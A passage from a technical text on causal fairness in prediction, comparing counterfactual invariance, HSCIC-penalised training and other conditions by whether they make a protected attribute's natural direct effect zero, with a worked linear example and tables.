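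The insurance predictor X − A also uses a descendant of A and is invariant. Its variables can be continuous, so the theorem does not apply directly, but its invariance depends on a similar coincidence, that A shifts X by the same amount for everyone. Assumptions of this kind are common in statistics and may be good approximations, but independence tests cannot confirm them, and errors in the assumption can make the predictor respond to A. The theorem also concerns only exact invariance, and a predictor that is not exactly invariant may still respond to A too little to matter.

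### A sufficient condition

Quinzan and colleagues nevertheless give an independence condition that does guarantee counterfactual invariance in their sense. Suppose we know the causal graph, though not its equations, and want invariance given a set W that contains mediators. The theorem requires the following:

1. S is a valid adjustment set for the joint effect of A and W on the outcome.
2. Every parent of a variable in W, apart from A itself, is also in W or is A.
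3. The equation for each of these variables is injective in its noise, so that once we know the variable's parents, different noise values always produce different values of the variable.
4. The prediction is independent of A and W together, among people with the same S.

The injectivity assumption lets us work out a person's noise from their features. In the running example, R = 2A + U1 satisfies it, because U1 = R − 2A. The equation for the department in the simplified Berkeley model does not satisfy it, because a woman chooses science if U_D is below 0.5 and a man if it is below 0.7. If a woman chose arts, her U_D could be anything from 0.5 to 1, so we can't tell from her features whether she would have chosen science as a man, only that there is a 40% chance of it.

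When injectivity holds, each person's features determine a single counterfactual value for every mediator, so changing A is equivalent to setting A and the mediators to known values. We can use the adjustment set to compute the resulting distribution from the data, and by the fourth condition that distribution is the same for all such values.

This does not contradict the results of Fawkes and Evans, because the theorem's conclusion concerns distributions. In the XOR example, the theorem's conditions hold because Y is independent of A and there are no mediators. Its conclusion also holds, even though every individual's outcome changes. Fawkes and Evans prove that if W is a valid adjustment set, independence from A given W is equivalent to equal distributions given W.

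Second, the theorem makes stronger assumptions when W contains mediators. Fawkes and Evans show that if W includes a mediator on which the outcome depends, no additional independence conditions can guarantee even distributional invariance. Quinzan and colleagues exclude this case by requiring the prediction to be independent of the mediators as well as A, given S.

That requirement is severe because a predictor that is a fixed function of A, the mediators and S can meet it only by using S alone. Among people with the same S, predictions can differ only through A and the mediators, so if they are jointly independent of A and the mediators, they must be constant. When A does not affect S, the predictors that meet the requirement are just those that use only non-descendants of A. The running example has no confounders, so S is empty and only a constant prediction meets the requirement exactly.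 The predictor with λ = −4.5 is invariant and still informative, but it fails the requirement because it remains correlated with R and X.

### Training with a penalty

In practice, Quinzan and colleagues do not enforce the condition exactly. They train the predictor to minimise

prediction loss + γ × HSCIC,

where HSCIC, the Hilbert–Schmidt conditional independence criterion, measures how far the prediction is from being independent of A and W given S. A kernel is a function that scores the similarity of two data points, and it allows a whole distribution to be represented by its average similarity to every possible point. For each value s of S, the penalty compares two such representations: that of the joint distribution of Ŷ with A and W, and that of the distribution they would have if they were independent. With a suitable kernel, such as a Gaussian one, the distance is zero exactly when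 the independence holds. The method works for continuous attributes and for several attributes at once.

The weight γ sets the balance between accuracy and invariance, and Quinzan and colleagues note that it cannot be determined from the data. They suggest training an unconstrained model first, deciding how much accuracy to give up, for example 5%, and then searching for the largest γ that keeps the drop in accuracy within this limit.

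In simulations, invariance can be measured by the variance of counterfactuals (VCF), which is the variance of each person's prediction as A takes different values, averaged over people. In the running example with λ = 0 and two equally common values of A, everyone's prediction moves by 4.5, so the VCF is 4.5²/4, or about 5.1. Computing the VCF requires the true causal model, so it is not available for real decisions.

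Their main simulations used 10,000 records, 80% of them for training, and estimated the VCF from 1,000 people and 500 values of A. The comparison methods were a model that left out A and two methods proposed by Kusner and colleagues, one using only non-descendants and the other using residuals.

- As γ increased, the VCF fell and the prediction error rose. A small HSCIC went with a small VCF, and the VCF also fell when A had 10 or 50 dimensions.
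- In a simulation where the noise was not additive, some values of γ gave both a lower error and a lower VCF than the residual method. This is a favourable test for the new method, because the residual method assumes additive noise.
- The predictor that used only non-descendants had a VCF of exactly zero but a larger error than the penalised predictor had at a VCF close to zero.

The last comparison fits the argument above, since the penalised predictor can be more accurate only by keeping a little of the information in the mediators. If the penalty reached zero, the predictor would lose this advantage.

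Quinzan and colleagues also tested the method on simple images of shapes, where A was the shape's horizontal position. The VCF came close to zero, again with a larger prediction error. On the Adult income data, they treated sex and age as protected attributes and marital status, education, occupation, working hours and type of employer as mediators. Where the VCF was close to zero, accuracy was about the same as with non-descendants alone and higher than with Chiappa's path-specific method. For γ of 5 or more, the model that ignored sex and age was more accurate but less invariant.

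The Adult results are weaker evidence than the simulations. Nobody knows the true counterfactuals for these people, so Quinzan and colleagues estimated a causal model with neural networks and computed the VCF from it. Injectivity is also doubtful for features such as marital status, which have only a few values. Many life circumstances lead to the same recorded category, so a married man's record does not determine whether he would be married if he were a woman.

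The penalty also slows training, by a factor of between two and several hundred according to Quinzan and colleagues, although approximations can reduce the slowdown. *Efficient Conditionally Invariant Representation Learning* (2022) compares it with a newer penalty, CIRCE, on synthetic data. The two gave similar trade-offs between error and VCF when the attribute had many dimensions. In another comparison, HSCIC became less efficient as the number of dimensions grew and failed completely at 20.

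## Which kinds of invariance make the direct effect zero

A predictor trained to be counterfactually invariant can still have a nonzero natural direct effect (NDE). Invariance takes several forms, and developers also rely on simpler conditions, such as leaving the protected attribute out of the inputs. Some of these guarantee an NDE of zero, while others do so only under further assumptions. Enforcing total invariance can introduce a direct effect into a predictor that had none.

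The running example shows how much the conditions differ. When we set both A and the resolving variable R by intervention, the prediction is Ŷ(a, r) = (λ + 1.5)a + 1.5r + 0.5U2. The NDE is therefore λ + 1.5, while the natural indirect effect (NIE) is 3 for every λ. The table shows four ways a developer might choose λ. Its last column gives the variance of counterfactuals (VCF), computed for two equally common values of A. The VCF is zero under total invariance.

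| What the developer does | λ | Total effect | NDE | VCF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves A out | 0 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 5.06 |
| Subtracts 3A, A's direct influence on the proxy, from X | −1.5 | 3 | 0 | 2.25 |
| Subtracts the group average, 5A, from X | −2.5 | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| Subtracts the group averages from both X and R | −4.5 | 0 | −3 | 0 |

As λ falls from 0 to −4.5, the predictor gets steadily closer to total invariance. The NDE reaches zero partway through this range, then grows in the opposite direction.

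### Using only variables that A does not affect

Suppose every input to the predictor is a non-descendant of A. Changing A then leaves all the inputs as they were. So does setting R, because R is a descendant of A and anything that R affects is therefore a descendant of A too. For every person,

Ŷ(a, R(a′)) = Ŷ(a′) = Ŷ(a),

so the direct, indirect and total effects are all zero, as is every path-specific effect.

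This argument relies only on the graph, so it holds even with nonlinear equations and hidden confounders. It fails if the developer has overlooked an arrow from A to one of the inputs. Even when it holds, the groups may have different average predictions, because a common cause can link A to an input that A does not affect.

### Invariance at fixed R

Invariance at fixed R means that Ŷ(a, r) = Ŷ(a′, r) for every person and every value r. One of those values is the person's own R(a′), and substituting it gives

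Ŷ(a, R(a′)) = Ŷ(a′, R(a′)) = Ŷ(a′).

The NDE is the average of the difference, so it is zero. Substituting R(a) instead shows that the NDE is also zero with the other group as the baseline, so the choice of baseline, which mattered so much for Berkeley, doesn't matter here. The effect is zero within every subgroup as well. We don't need cross-world independence, because we make the substitution for each person before averaging.

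The equality has to hold for all values of r at once. Suppose R(0) is a random number U between 0 and 1, and the prediction is 1 if A = 1 and R = U, and 0 otherwise. For any r chosen in advance, changing A makes no difference with probability 1, because U almost never equals r. But R(0) always equals U, so the NDE is 1. No practical predictor looks like this, but it would satisfy a definition that only required the equality to hold with probability 1 for each r separately.

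The simplest way to achieve invariance at fixed R is to use only inputs that A cannot influence once R is fixed. An input meets this condition if every directed path from A to it passes through R or ends at R. Kilbertus and colleagues call this restriction the canonical way to avoid unresolved discrimination. In the running example, it leaves R as the only usable feature. The predictor with λ = −1.5 is also invariant at fixed R, but its invariance comes from two influences cancelling.

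Invariance at fixed R also extends from scores to decisions, because a person whose score stays the same gets the same decision. An average effect of zero on scores does not guarantee a zero effect on decisions. Plecko and Bareinboim warn that a causal influence that is absent from a score may reappear once a threshold turns the score into a decision. For example, suppose everyone has a score of 0.6 under a′, and changing A to a with R held at baseline gives half of them 0.8 and the other half 0.4. The NDE on the score is zero. If the employer hires everyone who scores at least 0.5, the NDE on hiring is −50 percentage points.

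### Zero controlled direct effects

A weaker condition requires only that the average prediction be the same under a and a′ when R is set to the same value, so that E[Ŷ(a, r)] = E[Ŷ(a′, r)] for every r. An experimenter who can set both A and R can check this condition, but it does not guarantee that the NDE is zero.

For a counterexample, let U be a fair coin with values 0 and 1, and let R(0) = U. Under A = 0, the prediction is always 1/2. Under A = 1, it is 1 if r equals U and 0 otherwise. For either value of r, half of the population has U = r, so the average prediction under A = 1 is 1/2 and the controlled direct effect is zero. But if we hold R at its baseline value R(0), it equals U for everyone, so every prediction under A = 1 is 1 and the NDE is 1/2.

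To see what is missing, we can write the NDE as

Σ E[Ŷ(a, r) − Ŷ(a′, r) | R(a′) = r, c] p(R(a′) = r | c) p(c),

summed over r and the covariate values c. If Ŷ(a, r) and Ŷ(a′, r) are each independent of R(a′) among people with the same C, we can drop R(a′) = r from the condition. What remains in each term is the controlled direct effect among people with covariates c. The NDE is therefore zero if cross-world independence holds and the controlled direct effects are zero at every combination of r and c.

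The coin example violates a different requirement depending on whether C includes U. If C doesn't include U, cross-world independence fails, because U determines both R(0) and the response to A. If C includes U, cross-world independence holds, but the controlled direct effects given C are +1/2 where r = U and −1/2 elsewhere.

A predictor can respond to U only through its recorded inputs, so its auditor has an advantage over someone who studies human decisions. If one input records U and A does not affect that input, the auditor can discover the problem by adding that input to C. If A does affect the input, the input is a mediator and the auditor cannot use it as a covariate.

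Developers can also aim for this condition during training. In 2020, Di Stefano, Hickey and Vasileiou proposed adding a penalty on the controlled direct effect to the training loss. Whether such a penalty also removes the NDE depends on what it averages over. In the earlier example where two departments have opposite 20-point biases, a penalty on the equally weighted average of the two effects would be zero, although the NDE with women as the baseline is 12 points.

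The general procedure of Kilbertus and colleagues has the same weakness. They replace R with a random draw from its distribution in the whole population, then require the distribution of predictions to be the same for every value of A. Suppose a predictor gives each applicant the admission rate for their sex and department, and men and women apply in equal numbers. A randomly drawn department is then equally likely to be either one, so both sexes score 40% half the time and 60% the other half. The predictor meets this requirement even though its NDE is 12 points. This cannot happen in the linear models that Kilbertus and colleagues use as their illustration, because A has the same influence at every value of R.

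### Independence given R and C

The conditions so far concern counterfactual predictions, but we can check from ordinary records whether Ŷ is independent of A among people with the same R and C. If it is, then E[Ŷ | a, r, c] = E[Ŷ | a′, r, c] wherever both groups occur. The mediation formula averages the differences between these two expectations, so it gives an NDE of zero. Using the other group as the baseline changes the weights, but the average is still zero.

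This proof holds only if the formula gives the NDE. As Robins and colleagues recount, Pearl showed that it does when the noise terms in the causal model are independent. They are independent in the running example, so the test works. With λ = −1.5, the prediction is 1.5R + 0.5U2, and people with the same test score have the same average prediction in both groups. At the same test score, the average prediction for people with A = 1 is 1.5 points higher than for the other group when λ = 0, and 3 points lower when λ = −4.5.

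Now suppose that family wealth, which nobody records, raises both the test score and the proxy, so that U2 = U1 + V, where V is independent noise. Substituting U1 = R − 2A into the predictor gives

Ŷ = (λ + 0.5)A + 2R + 0.5V.

The prediction is now independent of A given R when λ = −0.5. But hidden wealth does not change what happens when we intervene, so the NDE is still λ + 1.5, which is 1 here. A predictor with a direct effect therefore passes the independence test, while the predictor with λ = −1.5, which has no direct effect, fails it.

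The reason is that people with the same test score are no longer comparable. Someone with A = 1 gained 2 points on the test from A, so their U1 must be 2 points lower than that of someone with the same score and A = 0. On average, they come from less wealthy families, which lowers their proxy and hides part of the advantage that A gives them.

The independence must also be conditional on R rather than on another variable. In the earlier income case, where A is 1 or −1, the score that is independent of A given repayment is income minus A. If income is the resolving variable, changing A from −1 to 1 with income fixed lowers the score by 2, so the NDE is −2. Using income alone as the score would give an NDE of zero but violate equalized odds.

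### Total invariance

A totally invariant predictor has a total effect of zero. Since the total effect is the sum of the NDE and the NIE,

NDE = −NIE.

A totally invariant predictor has zero direct effect only if its indirect effect is also zero. If A has an average influence on the prediction through R, the direct effect must be equal and opposite to that influence.

In the running example with λ = −4.5, the person with U1 = 1 and U2 = −2 has a prediction of 0.5 under either value of A. If we change A to 1 but keep the test score at 1, the proxy becomes 2 and the prediction falls to −4.5 + 1 + 1 = −2.5. The direct effect is −3 for this person and everyone else.

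Making a predictor totally invariant can also create a direct effect. The predictor Ŷ = R has an NDE of zero. Subtracting the group averages makes it totally invariant, but the resulting predictor, R − 2A, has an NDE of −2. If R is a legitimate job test, the new predictor gives people in one group lower scores than people in the other with the same test result, which the *Carson* test forbids. Someone who considers the job test tainted would see the subtraction as a correction. The choice between total invariance and a zero NDE is therefore the same as the earlier choice of which variables to treat as resolving.

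A predictor can satisfy both requirements, but at a price. Let the weights on A, R and X be λ, ρ and ξ. The NDE is λ + 3ξ and the NIE is 2ρ + 2ξ. Both are zero only if λ = −3ξ and ρ = −ξ, which gives

Ŷ = ξ(X − R − 3A) = ξU2.

Such a predictor uses only the part of the proxy that neither A nor the test score explains, and it contains no information about how well the person did on the test.

#### Conditioning on R does not hold it fixed

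Comparing only people with the same R does not repair total invariance. Quinzan and colleagues allow this comparison, since the set W in their definition can include R, but W describes people as they were before the intervention. Knowing that someone has R = 3 helps us work out their noise terms, but does not keep their test score at 3 when we change A.

Suppose the person we have been following has A = 1 and therefore R = 3. To find Ŷ(0), we set A to 0 and let the score fall to 1. The NDE instead compares predictions that use the same score. We write R = r after a vertical bar to select people whose score is r, and r inside the brackets of Ŷ(a, r) to set their score to r.

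No choice of W makes the definition guarantee an NDE of zero. Fawkes and Evans prove that total invariance implies equal distributions given any set of variables, so the predictor with λ = −4.5 satisfies the definition for every W, yet its NDE is still −3. The predictor with λ = −1.5 has an NDE of zero but fails the definition with W = {R}, because changing A raises everyone's prediction by 3 through the test score.

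Informal descriptions of counterfactual fairness can obscure what it holds fixed. Quinzan and colleagues introduce it by asking whether a person would have received the same outcome had their gender, race or age been different "with all else being equal". Taken literally, that describes invariance at fixed R and is close to the wording in *Carson*. But the formal definition lets everything downstream of A change. Bhadane and colleagues describe the same criterion as invariance "in a given context", where the context again determines which people we consider, not what we hold fixed.

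The path-specific criterion of Kusner and colleagues, which sets R to its observed value, does imply a zero NDE in the baseline group. For someone with A = a′, the observed R is R(a′), so the criterion requires Ŷ(a, R(a′)) = Ŷ(a′). The NDE is the difference between the means of these two predictions, so it is zero in this group. If nothing confounds A, or if C accounts for all the confounding, the NDE is also zero for the whole population, because the baseline group's response represents everyone else's.

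With confounding, the direct effect outside the baseline group can differ from the effect inside it. Suppose half of the population has A = 1 and R = 1, but would have had R = 0 if A had been 0. The other half has A = 0, and R = 1 whatever A is. A predictor gives 1 to anyone with A = 1 and R = 0, and 0 to everyone else. Everyone has R = 1, so changing A while holding R at its observed value never changes a prediction. But with A = 0 as the baseline, the first half has R(0) = 0, and switching A to 1 while keeping R at 0 would change their prediction from 0 to 1, so the NDE is 1/2.

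#### What the published theorems imply

Quinzan and colleagues leave path-specific counterfactuals for future work. The conclusion of their theorem is invariance as they define it, which alone does not make the NDE zero, as the example with λ = −4.5 shows. But the theorem's premise is much stronger, and it makes the NDE zero when W contains R.

The premise requires the prediction to be independent of A and W jointly among people with the same adjustment variables S. The proof then shows that, for people with any given observed values of A and the mediators, the distribution of predictions would be the same whatever values we set A and the mediators to. The NDE is defined by one such setting, which changes A and leaves R at its baseline value. Under the theorem's injectivity assumption, a person's features also determine what R and the other mediators would be. The average prediction therefore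 stays the same under this change, so the NDE is zero.

This argument fails if W does not contain R. With no confounders and an empty W, the premise only requires Ŷ to be independent of A, and the predictor with λ = −4.5 satisfies it.

A developer who puts R in W gets a zero NDE but also removes the influence through R that everyone had agreed to accept. In the Adult experiment by Quinzan and colleagues, S consisted of race and nationality, so a predictor that met the premise exactly would have to predict income from those two features alone. Sex and age would have no direct effect on this predictor, but it would hardly be fair. The penalty used in training only approximates the premise, so a trained predictor can keep some information from the mediators, and its NDE has to be checked separately. A small VCF would not show that the NDE is small, since the VCF is zero for λ = −4.5.

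*DISCO* (2025) shows that an image classifier satisfying a particular conditional independence uses only the direct causal path from the label to the image and is counterfactually invariant to the remaining variables. The label is what the classifier predicts, so the result does not concern the direct effect of a protected attribute on a prediction. Fawkes and Evans found that no set of independences implies invariance for individuals, so the result must also rest on further assumptions or use a distributional notion of invariance.

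### Leaving the attribute out

With λ = 0 the predictor does not use A but still has an NDE of 1.5 through the proxy. Leaving A out is enough to make the NDE zero if every directed path from A to an input passes through R or ends at R. Changing A with R fixed then changes none of the inputs, so the predictor is invariant at fixed R.

Kilbertus and colleagues prove a similar result for proxies. Leaving a proxy out of the inputs avoids proxy discrimination if no directed path leads from the proxy to any of the remaining features. In both cases, dropping a variable works only when that variable doesn't influence any of the remaining inputs.

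Randomising the attribute during training has the same limitation. In a 2023 version of their paper, Quinzan and colleagues made 50 copies of each training record, gave each copy a random value of A and left the other features and the outcome unchanged. The random values do not help a network predict the outcome, but the mediators still reflect the original value of A. The VCF was 3.12 for a network trained on these records, 9.01 for one that ignored A, and 0.35 for their own method at its stronger setting. The first two networks should behave almost identically, so the sizes of these differences are weak evidence.

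### Why a zero effect does not imply invariance

A predictor can have an NDE of zero without being invariant at fixed R. Effects on different people can cancel, as they nearly did at Berkeley. The NDE also leaves out values of R that the baseline group never has, so it can be zero despite a direct effect at those values, even when no effects cancel.

Suppose a predictor subtracts one point from the score of anyone who has A = 1 and an advanced certificate. Suppose also that everyone would have the certificate under A = 1 and nobody would under A = 0. With A = 0 as the baseline, we change A to 1 while nobody has the certificate, so no score changes and the NDE is zero. Yet every person with A = 1 loses a point because of A. With A = 1 as the baseline, everyone keeps the certificate when we change A to 0, and the scores rise by one point.

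A partial converse holds if the direct effect never has opposite signs for different people. When Ŷ(a, R(a′)) is at least as large as Ŷ(a′) for everyone, the average difference can be zero only if almost nobody's prediction changes. This still doesn't establish invariance at other values of R, as the certificate shows. In the running example, A shifts everyone's prediction by the same amount at every test score, so a zero NDE and invariance at fixed R are equivalent. Real predictors are rarely this simple, so an auditor who wants evidence of invariance should look at the controlled direct effects at separate values of R and C, and use both baselines.

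### Using the attribute to offset a proxy

The predictor with λ = −1.5 has no direct effect because it uses A to cancel the influence of A through the proxy. Kilbertus and colleagues derive the general rule for linear models. Let X = αA + βR + noise, and let the weights on A, R and X be λ, ρ and ξ. Once we fix R, the prediction depends on A only through the term

(λ + ξα)A,

so the constraint is λ = −ξα. Here α = 3 and ξ = 0.5, which gives −1.5.

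If the predictor has no access to A, the only way to satisfy the constraint is to set ξ to zero and drop the proxy. Kilbertus and colleagues point out that this also removes the path A → R → X → Ŷ, although R resolves it. In the running example, a developer could restore the lost influence by raising the weight on the test score from 1 to 1.5, which would return the NIE to 3 and keep the NDE at zero. But the developer could not restore U2, the information about individuals that only the proxy contains.

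The argument for the offset is that ignoring A treats people unequally here. With λ = 0, a person with A = 1 gets 1.5 points more than they would have got with A = 0 and the same test score. Subtracting 3A from the proxy makes it mean the same thing in both groups, so two people with the same test score and U2 get the same prediction. Similarly, if a pulse oximeter reads too high by a known amount for patients with dark skin, a clinician who corrects the reading treats patients more equally than one who takes it at face value.

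One argument against the offset is that applicants can see its effect. Two applicants with the same test score and the same proxy get predictions that differ by 1.5 points, and their files differ only in race or sex. If a court counted X as part of "everything else" in the *Carson* test, the predictor with the offset would have a direct effect of −1.5 and the one without it would have none. In the US, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 also forbids employers to adjust scores on employment-related tests on the basis of race or sex, and that ban could cover an offset in a hiring score if the score or the proxy counts as such a test.

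One can also object that the offset may be wrong for individuals, since the 3 in the equation for X may be only an average. Suppose A raises the proxy by 2 for half of the people and by 4 for the rest. The offset still makes the NDE zero, but changing A with R held fixed now lowers the predictions of the first half by 0.5 and raises those of the second half by 0.5. If A did not affect someone's proxy at all, the offset would lower their prediction by 1.5 points to correct for an advantage they never had.

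Developers also have to estimate the offset, and common shortcuts can give the wrong number. Subtracting the group average from X removes 5A instead of 3A, because it also removes the accepted influence through the test score, and the NDE becomes −1. Regressing X on A and R gives the correct coefficient, 3, in the original example, but with hidden family wealth it gives 1, which leads to λ = −0.5 and an NDE of 1. Kilbertus and colleagues similarly warn that using regression to remove a proxy's influence from other features can fail, because A is a common cause of the proxy and those features.

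Finally, the offset does not satisfy people who object to the proxy itself. The predictor still uses X, so the proxy discrimination described earlier remains even though the NDE is zero.

Much of this dispute depends on what X measures. The offset seems easiest to defend when X is a measurement that A distorts by about the same amount for everyone, and when someone has checked that amount against a better measurement. An oximeter reading could meet both conditions, but a neighbourhood probably could not, because the correction would depend on where each person would have lived had their race been different. For a proxy like neighbourhood, dropping it seems better unless U2 is very informative, because this achieves invariance at fixed R without using A or estimating α.

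### The conditions compared

| Condition | Is the NDE zero? | Further requirement or counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| Ŷ uses only non-descendants of A | Yes, for both baselines | Only that the graph is right |
| Invariance at fixed R | Yes, for both baselines | None |
| Zero controlled direct effect at every r | Not always | Needs cross-world independence and zero effects at every value of C; the coin example has an NDE of 1/2 |
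| Ŷ independent of A given R and C | If the mediation formula applies | With hidden family wealth, λ = −0.5 passes and has an NDE of 1 |
| Total invariance | Only if the NIE is also zero | λ = −4.5 has an NDE of −3 |
| Equal distributions of Ŷ(a) and Ŷ(a′) given observed R | Not always | λ = −4.5 again, because R still responds to A |
| Invariance with R set to each person's observed value | Yes in the baseline group | Needs no unmeasured confounding of A for the whole population |
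| A left out of the inputs | Not always | Needs every path from A to the inputs to go through R; λ = 0 has an NDE of 1.5 |
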